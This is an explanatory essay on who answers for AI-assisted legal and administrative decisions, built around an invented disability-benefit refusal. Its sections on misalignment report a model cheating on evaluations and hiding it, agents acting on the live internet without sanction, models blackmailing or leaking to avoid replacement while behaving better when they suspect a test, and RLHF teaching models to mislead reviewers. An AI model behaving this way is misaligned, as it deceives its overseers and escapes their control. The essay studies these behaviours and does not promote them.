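# Accountability for AI Output in Legal and Administrative Decisions

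## How a legal or administrative decision comes to have someone answerable for it

Courts and public agencies make decisions that bind people, such as sentencing a defendant, assessing a tax bill or refusing a benefits claim. Legal systems tie each decision to an identified person or body, who must account for it if asked by someone with the authority to do so. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply some of the material on which these decisions rest, including risk scores, file summaries, reconstructions of events, legal citations and sometimes a draft of the decision itself. *AI output* means any such material that reaches a decision-maker. *Admission* means that an institution lets the output count towards its decision. The term is broader than *admissibility*, which concerns only what a court may receive under the rules of evidence. It is difficult to set terms of admission under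 which someone still answers for the result.

A claim for disability benefit will serve as a recurring example. The claimant's file runs to several hundred pages of medical records, work history and forms. A language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned in other text, condenses the file into two pages and drafts a letter refusing the claim. An official signs the letter. Although this claim is invented, the US Social Security Administration does intend to improve the systems behind its disability determinations with AI, including a tool for analysing medical language, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

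### The parts of accountability

The usual definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. On his definition, one party (the actor) must explain and justify its conduct to another (the forum), which can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens, who compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions", proposed this as a narrow definition. In political speech, "accountability" often means little more than good government.

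The actor can be a person or an organisation, so in the benefit case it might be the official who signed or the agency as a whole. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, an audit office or a court. It need not be the actor's employer or principal, and a court that reviews a benefits agency is neither. One actor usually answers to several forums at once. The agency explains its spending to auditors and the fairness of its refusals to judges, and accounting well for the spending does not show that the refusals were fair. Accountability also requires an obligation to explain, which a voluntary press release does not meet because the agency chooses what to say and to whom.

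Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because, he argues, the possibility of them, even if none follow, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. A forum may also block or amend a decision without acting against the person who made it. In benefit cases, the usual consequence is that the refusal is overturned and the official keeps the job.

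Accountability in this sense concerns past decisions. An agency that consults disability groups before it buys a language model does something useful, but it has not yet accounted for any decision to refuse an application.

Finding the cause of a wrong refusal is only part of holding someone accountable for it. A misfiled scan or a misread date may explain the error completely, and the forum will want to know about it. But *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists assigning causality alongside assigning responsibility, applying standards to conduct and the reasons for it, and having the means to sanction. A software fault that causes a refusal cannot justify it before a tribunal. Blame is a moral verdict on a person, and an official who carefully applied defective guidance may deserve none but still have to explain the outcome. Legal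 liability is a duty to pay or to undergo a penalty, and someone can be accountable without being liable. In common-law countries, judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their judgments, but they normally give reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn their decisions.

### How the law gives a decision an author

Before anyone can answer for a decision, the law has to settle whose decision it is, a step known as attribution. This usually starts with a statute that gives a power to a particular office, such as a secretary of state, a commissioner or a tribunal. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that under English law the office-holder must not pass the power to someone else, because the person Parliament chose would then not be making the decision and could escape a responsibility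 that belongs to that office.

Nobody expects a minister to read every visa application, however. Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), English courts have accepted that authorised officials inside a department may exercise the minister's powers. The decision remains the minister's in law, and the minister answers for it. Sales warns against assuming that this doctrine covers automated systems, or that a statute permitting delegation to a person also permits delegation to software. Some legislatures go further and require a human decision-maker. An official may still take advice from anyone, so long as the adviser does not dictate the result. Sales gives the example of a Home Secretary who abdicated a power by acting as a "rubber stamp" for what others had recommended.

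A duty to give reasons connects a decision to the thinking of the person who made it. English common law imposes no general duty of this kind on public bodies, but statutes often do, and courts imply one where a decision resembles a judge's or where fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1994) the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary fixing the period a prisoner must serve has to show "how his mind is working". This requirement presupposes that someone thought about the case, which is also why courts distrust reasons that an authority writes only after being sued.

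In the United States, a court reviews an agency's action on the administrative record, which is broadly the material the agency had before it when it decided. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes records, reasons and disclosure as devices that let generalist judges check expert agencies without needing the same expertise. The drawback, on Caputo's account, is that judges often check procedure as a stand-in for substance. On judicial review, English courts ordinarily hear no oral evidence and order no disclosure of documents. They rely instead on a duty of candour, under which the authority must explain all the relevant facts to the court. Both arrangements depend on the agency knowing how it reached its decision.

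The last link is a reviewing body with power over the result. On judicial review, an English court considers whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision-maker stayed within the legal limits of the power, and whether the outcome fell within the range of reasonable responses, but it does not decide the claim again. If the decision fails on any of these grounds, the court can quash it, depriving it of legal effect, and the authority must normally decide afresh. Benefit claimants often have a fuller remedy before they reach a court. An American claimant can ask for reconsideration of a refusal and then take the case to an administrative law judge, who holds a hearing and looks at the claim anew. Accountability also extends beyond the individual official to the institution. Sheehy and Ng (2024) note in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that the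 accountable person in administrative law is often an agency head or minister, whom the courts can call to account.

So a signed refusal comes with a power the signer holds, a judgement the signer has made, reasons, a file, and someone who can undo the refusal. AI output rarely undermines all of these at once, and which ones it weakens depends on where in the process it enters.

### Four routes by which AI output enters

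A party to a case may offer AI output as **evidence**, for example a computer reconstruction of a collision, or a program's estimate that two recordings contain the same voice. Without AI, a witness or an expert would swear to the point, the other side would cross-examine, and the judge would rule on whether the evidence was admissible. With AI, a witness still testifies, but she may be able to say only that she ran the program correctly and that it returned this result. If she can't explain why it did, the court is less able to get answers that bear on the conclusion.

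**Filings** are the documents that parties and their lawyers submit: pleadings, legal argument, applications. The person who signs a filing is answerable for it. In US federal civil cases, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who has not. A lawyer who files a brief with precedents invented by a language model is still fully answerable for it. But judges and opponents used to treat the signature as fair assurance that somebody had read the cases, and a model can produce plausible citations faster than anyone can read them. The court and the other side therefore have to do the checking. If they miss an error and the judge relies on it, the error is repeated in a decision under the judge's name.

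A third route is the **score or flag** that sorts cases before anyone decides them. Sales mentions a Home Office tool that gave visa applications risk ratings, with significant effects on the outcome, and an algorithm that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to select benefit claims for investigation. Selection can also favour the claimant. The Social Security Administration (2024) describes a predictive model, built on data from millions of past applications, that picks out disability claims in which an award is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain, so that staff can handle them quickly. Before such tools, a supervisor or caseworker chose which file to pull, and a manager could ask why. The official who now opens a flagged file answers for what happens next, but may not know why that file was selected. In many systems, the choice of whom to investigate or serve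 first is not a formal decision, so there is no duty to give reasons for it and there may be nothing to appeal. This makes it harder for the official to explain how the case was handled, and for the claimant to discover that a selection was made at all.

Decision-makers can also use scores in the decision itself. At sentencing, American courts have used COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether an offender is likely to commit further crimes. Sheehy and Ng therefore place AI-assisted and AI-made decisions on a spectrum, which includes using the system as an adviser, a factual input or a co-pilot.

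The benefit refusal belongs to the remaining route, the **summary or draft**. This route is not entirely new, since officials and judges have always worked from other people's summaries and drafts, as when a minister signs what civil servants wrote. But a junior who condenses a medical file can tell the official, if asked, what she left out and why she thought the second specialist's letter unimportant. She also answers to a supervisor, and her career is at stake. The model is not an actor in Bovens's sense, because it owes no explanation to anyone and cannot face consequences, so the official who signs is left solely accountable. The refusal letter still carries a genuine signature and gives reasons, and there is a file behind it. However, if the official read only the two-page summary, the person to whom the law gave the power may never have weighed the evidence, and the letter will not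 show this.

### How much AI output there is

The US federal government publishes one of the fuller public counts of government AI use. Every year civilian agencies list their uses of AI for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445.

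Sources disagree on how fast the total is growing. GovExec reports a 105 per cent rise from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total above 2,100. On either figure, part of the increase reflects changes in reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to broader reporting, with no major change in actual use.

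The federal inventory's count of 3,611 AI use cases overstates the use of AI in official decisions in some ways and understates it in others. It includes space science, office administration, planned projects and uses that agencies have already retired, which make up roughly 9 per cent. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* puts the number in deployment or in a pilot at 1,818. But the inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and because it lists only federal agencies' uses, it doesn't cover the courts or state governments. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify ordinary commercial products in bulk, instead of listing each one, unless a use is high-impact. This leaves a considerable gap in the information on drafts and summaries, since an OMB official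 told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

A single "use" can also involve many decisions. Brookings counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing. The agency processes millions of disability claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), so one use could affect a very large number of people.

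The figure of 445 depends on a legal test that agencies apply to themselves. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on federal AI use treats a use as high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. The Biden administration's test was broader and covered systems that significantly influenced an outcome. Agencies have since ruled out 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many of them did so on the grounds that the AI was not the principal basis, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, said it can be very hard to tell whether an AI output is the principal basis for a decision.

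In his guidance on federal hiring, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Scott Kupor (2026), director of the Office of Personnel Management, says an AI summary is generally not a principal basis for a decision when the official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that. If officials merely ratify the output, it is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure. If the same reasoning applies to the benefit refusal, the same software and the same signed letter would be high-impact or not depending on what the official did before signing, which an annual list of systems cannot capture.

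### Legibility and its reversal

An inventory of this kind lets outsiders see a little way into government. The political scientist James C. Scott supplied the usual word for the reverse, government seeing into society, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He calls a society *legible* when officials can read it because families have fixed surnames, maps show who owns the land, and everyone uses the same weights and measures. States worked hard to make societies legible because they cannot easily tax or conscript people they cannot find. The Domesday survey of 1085, to which Bovens traces the roots of the word "accountability", is an early case. William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed it.

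Bovens observes that the direction of account-giving has since almost reversed, so that citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. Caputo reverses Scott's term "legibility" in the same way. He calls the result "scrutability", which he describes as something like the inverse of Scott's term, meaning how comprehensible regulators are to the world. A plainer name is *institutional legibility*, the degree to which outsiders can see how an institution reached a decision and who is responsible for it. An institution can make one of these clear without the other. An agency might publish full technical documentation of a scoring model while no official will take responsibility for a particular score, or it might put a name at the foot of every letter but keep the grounds for the decision obscure.

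Accountability requires legibility, but legibility is not enough. Caputo says this of scrutability and Bovens of transparency, since information open to everyone need not be scrutinised by any particular forum. Volume can also make a decision hard to follow. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, find official disclosures both hyper-technical and formulaic, and point out that trade-secrecy rules shield technical details of the digital tools that agencies buy from private vendors. Many of these problems predate AI, and Caputo thinks AI could even help by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions behind an agency's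 conclusion. In the current federal inventory, however, Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the information about risk controls that OMB requires.

In the benefit case, the agency holds the claimant's diagnoses, her earnings and her account of what she can no longer do, but all she can see of its work is one letter, with an official's name and reasons that may be well written. Unless the agency chooses to disclose it, she cannot learn from the letter that a model selected which parts of her medical history the official would see.

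## The view that the danger is a system with the wrong aims

On one view, the trouble in the benefit case starts with the software that chose those parts of the claimant's history. An AI system does what its training rewarded, which can differ from what the people who built or bought it wanted. Researchers call this mismatch *misalignment*, and a signature added afterwards doesn't change it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

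Developers can seldom measure the thing they want, so they pick a *proxy*, something measurable that usually accompanies it, and train the system to score well on that. Training favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour nobody had in mind. Gabriel gives the example of an AI agent trained to maximise points in a boat-racing computer game. It ran up a high score by going round in circles and never finished the race.

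LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it stands for. His main example is predictive policing, whose stated purpose is to reduce crime by sending officers where they are needed. Nobody can observe future crime, so the models learn from past arrests, which are a better measure of police activity than of crime. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the model sends more officers there, and they make more arrests.

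On the misalignment account, a more capable system makes the problem worse, because it finds more ways to score well without achieving the aim. Gabriel warns that even when a proxy is almost right, the behaviour that scores highest on it could be disastrous. People also cannot check each action of a system that works faster than they can read. People who hold this view therefore want the aim settled and tested before the system handles a case.

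### What a system should do, and whether it does it

Gabriel divides alignment into a normative part, deciding which values or principles a system should follow, and a technical part, getting the system to follow them reliably. Suppose the law lets claimants supply a missing form late. If the agency designs a drafting model to refuse every claim with a missing form, the fault is normative, and testing whether the model works as designed won't reveal it. The fault is technical if the agency designs the model to allow for late forms but the model overlooks them.

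The normative question is difficult even for a single letter. An official who types "draft a refusal" may get a persuasive refusal of a valid claim, because that was the instruction. She presumably intended a refusal only if the file supported one. A model that served the claimant's interests would search the file for evidence that could support the claim. Gabriel treats instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as separate possible targets for alignment, and here they could produce different letters.

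Some researchers hope to solve the technical part first and load in the right values later. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it, because the way developers build a system may limit the values it can take on. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, suits aims that can be added up, such as total happiness. Rights fit less well, since a right protects one person even when others would gain from overriding it. An entitlement to a benefit protects a claimant in the same way. A model could raise an agency's overall accuracy while making more errors about rare illnesses, and the claimants with those illnesses would still lose something the law gave them.

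### Approval as a stand-in for validity

Suppose the agency wants a model that gets decisions right. Checking whether a claim is valid is slow and expensive because it requires reviewing the whole file and sometimes holding a hearing. The agency already has records of which drafts caseworkers signed, so it trains the model on those signatures instead.

Training now rewards any change to a letter that makes a caseworker more likely to sign it. Some of these changes improve the decision. Caseworkers send back letters that get dates wrong or apply the wrong legal test, so the model makes fewer of those errors. Other changes affect only how the letter looks. A caseworker with ten minutes and a two-page summary cannot notice a specialist's report that the summary omits. She may go back to the file if the letter discusses the report, but she will sign if the letter leaves it out. Over many rounds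 the model learns to write refusals that caseworkers will sign, and its approval rate can rise even if it gets no better at telling valid claims from invalid ones. This can happen without the model or anyone else intending to deceive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect with real reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on people's ratings.) They had a small language model answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then trained it further with a program that imitated human ratings. Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer against the passage. After the training, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on which of two rating programs they used,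 but accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one program and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the other. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence.

Those figures are probably too high. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that, in about 86 to 88 per cent of examples, the model did not have enough text to work out the answer. The program that scored the model's arguments received none of the passage. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the effect disappeared. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. They also accept that optimising for human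 feedback creates incentives to mislead.

Chandna and colleagues' critique makes the original result more relevant to casework in one respect. The experiment rewarded persuasive answers when the scorer could not see the source document. They regard this as a bug that a commercial developer would want to fix, but an agency that rewards signatures from officials who have read only the summary would create much the same incentive.

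The problem has also appeared in a commercial product, ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated tests, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Chandna and colleagues distinguish such feedback from the ratings of people hired to judge answers. A caseworker with a queue of claims is closer to the ChatGPT user, because she signs to get the work done rather than to grade the model.

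### Why better records would not repair it

The agency might respond by logging every draft, naming the official and stating the grounds in each letter. On the misalignment account, these measures document the error without correcting it. If the model has learned to omit inconvenient reports, the refusal will still be wrong, even though the log accurately shows that the model produced a summary, an official read it and the letter agrees with it.

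The error also repeats. A careless caseworker affects only her own files, but one model may handle every claim the agency receives and will tend to make the same mistake in files with the same features. An appeal corrects one refusal without changing the model. When claimants give up, their refusals look sound, and if the agency later trains on its past decisions, those refusals will count as correct answers, much as arrests count as crime in LaCroix's example. Training could also reward the statement of grounds itself, which is one reason researchers study whether a model's stated reasoning matches what produced its answer.

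This argument is stronger against the claim that records can fix the fault than against the claim that they can help find it. A single refusal that overlooks a specialist's report looks like a mistake, and reviewers can find a pattern only by comparing the records of many refusals.

### Models that act against instructions

Evaluators have recently reported misbehaviour in far more capable models. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measuring length by how long a person would need. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected cheating, which it defined as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies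 that the task forbids, more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and adds that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

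METR also observed that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents, and said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

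In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found in July 2026 that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organisations. The institute had run the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, with 19 such actions in total. The instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. But OpenAI reports that they did not spell out how the agents could use the open internet, and the institute regards this as a possible contributing cause. Because the instructions did not fully state what the institute intended, these runs are weaker evidence that the agents disobeyed.

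Models may also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described simulations in which models with harmless business goals faced replacement or a conflict with their company's new direction. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information, and often disobeyed direct commands not to. In one experiment Anthropic told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of the time when it stated that it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz repeats these figures in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

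Anthropic had designed these scenarios to leave the models few options. Fortune (2025) reported that its researchers acknowledged that the scenarios forced a choice between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer alternatives. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) dispute that such results reveal malign aims. They argue that language models absorb patterns of human dealing, including coercion, from their training text and reproduce them in situations like those where people coerce one another. If they are right, "wrong aims" is a misleading description, but an institution that relied on the model would still face the same conduct.

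The difference between 55 and 6.5 per cent matters to anyone who relies on testing, because a good test result may not predict what the model does in use. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic has since written that choosing transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In simulations, UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, whereas OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, Astra broke security and safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

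These tests show that capable models sometimes depart from what people asked of them, but not how often a model would do so in casework. None of the tests involved benefit letters, and most gave models tools and a long series of steps, whereas a drafting model only writes a summary. The evidence on approval as a training target is more relevant to the benefit case.

### Whose values, and by what authority

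Critics object that the word "aligned" leaves out whose values a system follows and who had the right to choose them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a separate question of what right someone has to set and enforce a system's objectives, and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority as justified. A benefits model could follow its objective perfectly and still fail on both counts.

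The vagueness matters in practice because companies sell "value-aligned" products to governments. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that one parliament chose Anthropic's product based on the company's claim that Constitutional AI, its method of training a model on a written set of principles, is value-aligned. The paper also criticizes alignment research for rarely defining values. The OECD's AI principles call for "human-centered values", but *Position* (2026) describes such texts as compromises negotiated by their drafters, which do not show that anyone can encode the values they name.

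Alignment researchers can reply that they raised this question themselves. Gabriel asked in 2020 who has the right to decide which principles to encode, and argued that people who disagree about morality should look for fair ways to choose principles instead of trying to identify the true ones. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi observed that most technical discussion assumed one person and one AI agent, and called for serious thought about alignment with a whole society.

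LaCroix treats misalignment as a problem of delegation that can arise in three ways: the objective may be a poor proxy for what people want, people may be unable to see or verify what the system does, and the people with a stake in it may want different things. He asks whether a system is "aligned enough", for whom and at what cost, and treats the answer as a matter of governance. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes representing values in a structured form, which it compares to a grammar, so that people can examine whether algorithms and institutions embody them.

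Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, examine the organisational choices behind an aligned model, such as who rates its answers, under what guidelines, and how the organisation settles disagreements between raters. They also offer a method for detecting when an organisation uses the language of, say, community participation while still deciding on other grounds. Anyone who asked these questions in the benefit case would quickly learn that the raters were caseworkers and that no claimant had a say.

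The reply describes the theory better than most of the research. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, finds that work still concentrates on technical aspects and safety constraints, often leaves unclear whose values a system should reflect, and rarely justifies its design choices. LaCroix also points out that people can agree on a fair procedure for choosing an objective and still end up with a poor proxy for it, or with a system whose workings they cannot check.

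A benefits agency can define its system's aim more easily than the maker of a general chatbot can, because the legislature has already decided who is entitled to the benefit. If the system treats a caseworker's signature as a measure of entitlement, an engineer or a contractor may have made that choice because signatures were the data available. Nobody with the legislature's authority made it, but the law will still attribute each refusal to the agency.

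## The view that the danger is a decision nobody can be made to answer for

Suppose the agency corrects that choice. It stops rewarding signatures and trains the model on claims that experienced adjudicators examined in full, and in tests the model reaches the adjudicators' result 97% of the time. The agency then refuses a claim, and the claimant asks why. The official who signed the refusal letter can cite the tests, but they covered thousands of other people's files and don't explain the decision on her claim. If the official has no better answer, nobody can defend the decision, even if it is correct.

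For people who start from institutional legibility, the main danger is a decision nobody can be made to answer for. Even an accurate and well-behaved system can do harm if its output enters a decision in a way that leaves no one able to give, defend or revise the reasons. A claimant who doesn't get the reasons cannot tell what further evidence would help her on appeal. If the official can repeat the reasons but not defend them, a tribunal cannot establish whether the official weighed a specialist's report or never saw it. The agency may also need to revise its reasons years later. If a court changes how agencies must assess chronic pain, an agency that doesn't know which refusals depended on that assessment cannot find the ones to reopen.

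Someone who thinks the danger lies in wrong aims can reply that the claimant is legally entitled to the right answer, and that the agency would do more good by raising 97 to 99 than by explaining itself. But the figure of 97 measures agreement with adjudicators. Whether a damaged back rules out desk work is partly a matter of judgement. Adjudicators reach that judgement by argument, and tribunals correct it. If people stop giving reasons because the model now decides, the agency loses the standard it measured the model against.

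Accuracy also does not settle who is entitled to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) observe in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that researchers have paid far less attention to this question than to fairness. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that critics need to examine the organisation that deploys it.

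### A duty that stays with the institution

In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although AI sometimes makes this harder. His example is the Dutch tax authority, where an algorithm scored childcare-benefit claims and flagged some as possible fraud. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims with no information about the reasons for the scores. The authority still owed each family a defence of its reasoning, but its reviewers could not provide one.

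The essay condenses part of a longer article by Cofone, subtitled *Beyond Trustworthy AI*. "Trustworthy AI" is the usual name for a family of standards, the best known of which are the guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. The standards cover whether a system is robust, fair, transparent, respectful of privacy and open to human oversight. If Cofone is right about where the duty lies, a system can meet these standards while the agency's duty remains unmet, because the standards mostly describe a product and the duty concerns a decision about a particular person. Similarly, a hospital that buys a certified scanner still owes the patient a diagnosis that a doctor can defend. The European guidelines do list accountability, but chiefly in the form of audits and means of redress, which help the claimant but don't give the official the reason her claim failed.

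A standard could go further and require the software to explain each output, but that would help only if the agency were prepared to take responsibility for the explanation. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason Giving Without Reasoners*, draws attention to chatbots that can simulate reasoning. Once an agency has such a chatbot, a fluent explanation is no longer good evidence that anybody thought about the case.

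One court has treated the lack of an explanation as unlawful in itself, without relying on any particular score being wrong. According to Kluwer Tax Blog's *How Constitutional Principles Pave the Way to Explainable AI in Tax Law* (2022), the Hague District Court ruled that the Dutch authorities' use of SyRI, a risk-profiling system, was incompatible with the right to private life. The legislation behind SyRI did not specify which facts could justify a finding of increased risk, what type of algorithm the system used or how it analysed risk.

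### Reasons without an owner, and an owner without reasons

Caputo divides institutional legibility into two parts. *Decisional scrutability* is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a specific decision, and *responsibility scrutability* is whether they can identify the official or institution responsible for it.

In the benefit case, the agency might explain its refusal well, writing to the claimant that the system gives little weight to a report from any doctor who has not seen the patient in the past year, and that without her specialist's report the evidence fell short. She understands this but objects that the waiting list for the specialist is fourteen months long, so she asks who decided on the one-year rule. The caseworker did not, and the contractor replies that the pattern emerged from past decisions. The office that bought the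 system refers her back to the contractor. A tribunal may overturn the refusal, but the rule stays in place for the next claimant because nobody admits to having the power to change it.

The agency could instead have a named official take full responsibility for the refusal and give a direct telephone number, but offer no ground in the letter except that the medical evidence was insufficient under a numbered regulation. Caputo describes existing refusal letters similarly, as boilerplate that cites obscure criteria and leaves people unsure why they lost or what evidence they would need. He thinks a language model could write a better letter that sets out the jobs an expert believes the claimant can still do and the specific gap in her evidence. An agency that adopted such a model could therefore make its reasons clearer while making it harder to tell who is responsible.

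Caputo finds the same split at the top of government. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the President. The majority reasoned that when one elected person controls the executive, the public knows whom to blame. Caputo thinks this improves only responsibility scrutability, and doubts that the public can follow the many actions for which the President now nominally answers. A claimant can know that the President heads the benefits agency without knowing why it refused her claim. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, also warned that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing".

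### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Agencies had trouble identifying who was responsible for a decision long before they had AI. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. In the benefit case, an engineer chose the training data, a procurement officer accepted the contractor's test results, a manager allowed ten minutes for each file, and a caseworker signed the refusal. None of them alone would have produced a wrong refusal, and each can blame the others.

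Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed. He rejected the common solutions of blaming whoever is at the top, which ignores what that person knew and could have done, and blaming the whole organisation, which lets everyone in it escape responsibility. He also argued that officials' familiar excuses, such as having only given advice or the likelihood that someone else would have done the same, reduce their responsibility less than they suppose.

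Officials can use AI as one more excuse for decisions they made themselves. Every benefits agency, for example, has to choose how many valid claims it will wrongly refuse in order to avoid paying invalid ones. A manager who sets that balance as a threshold in the software and later attributes the refusals to the system is presenting a political choice as a technical result, which Caputo calls "value laundering".

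In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument than Thompson, who held each official partly responsible for the result. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they assume that one of them can predict and control it. But a machine that learns from its environment can acquire behaviour that neither could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them, and since the machine cannot bear blame itself, nobody is responsible. He called this the *responsibility gap*, and thought that society must either stop using such machines or accept the gap.

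The gap is narrower in the benefit case for two reasons. First, Matthias was concerned with moral responsibility, but an agency can be accountable without being to blame, and the law already attributes the refusal to the agency. Second, the claim that nobody could have foreseen the error is weaker than it was in 2004. The contractor may not know which report the model will omit from which file, but it can know that models omit evidence, and a person decides to deploy one anyway. Matthias's argument applies better to the individual caseworker, who chose neither the system nor the time allowed for checking it.

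In May 2026 an American court rejected an attempt to shift a decision onto a chatbot. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, recounts how two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, pasted descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that hoped to create an "inclusive" experience. DOGE adopted the outputs wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants. The government later argued that the exchange had only provided "context" for the decisions, which is close to the excuse about advice that Thompson discussed. The court rejected this defence because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. It found the terminations unconstitutional.

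The grants case was easy in this respect because a person had typed the criterion as a single sentence. Although nobody typed an instruction to discount reports more than a year old, a court could still attribute that rule to the agency. It would find it harder to identify anyone who could explain the rule.

### Treating AI as part of the bureaucracy

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that AI need not create such gaps. They call arrangements in which responsibility is lost "ethics sinks", and argue that these exist because somebody designed the technology or the institution that way.

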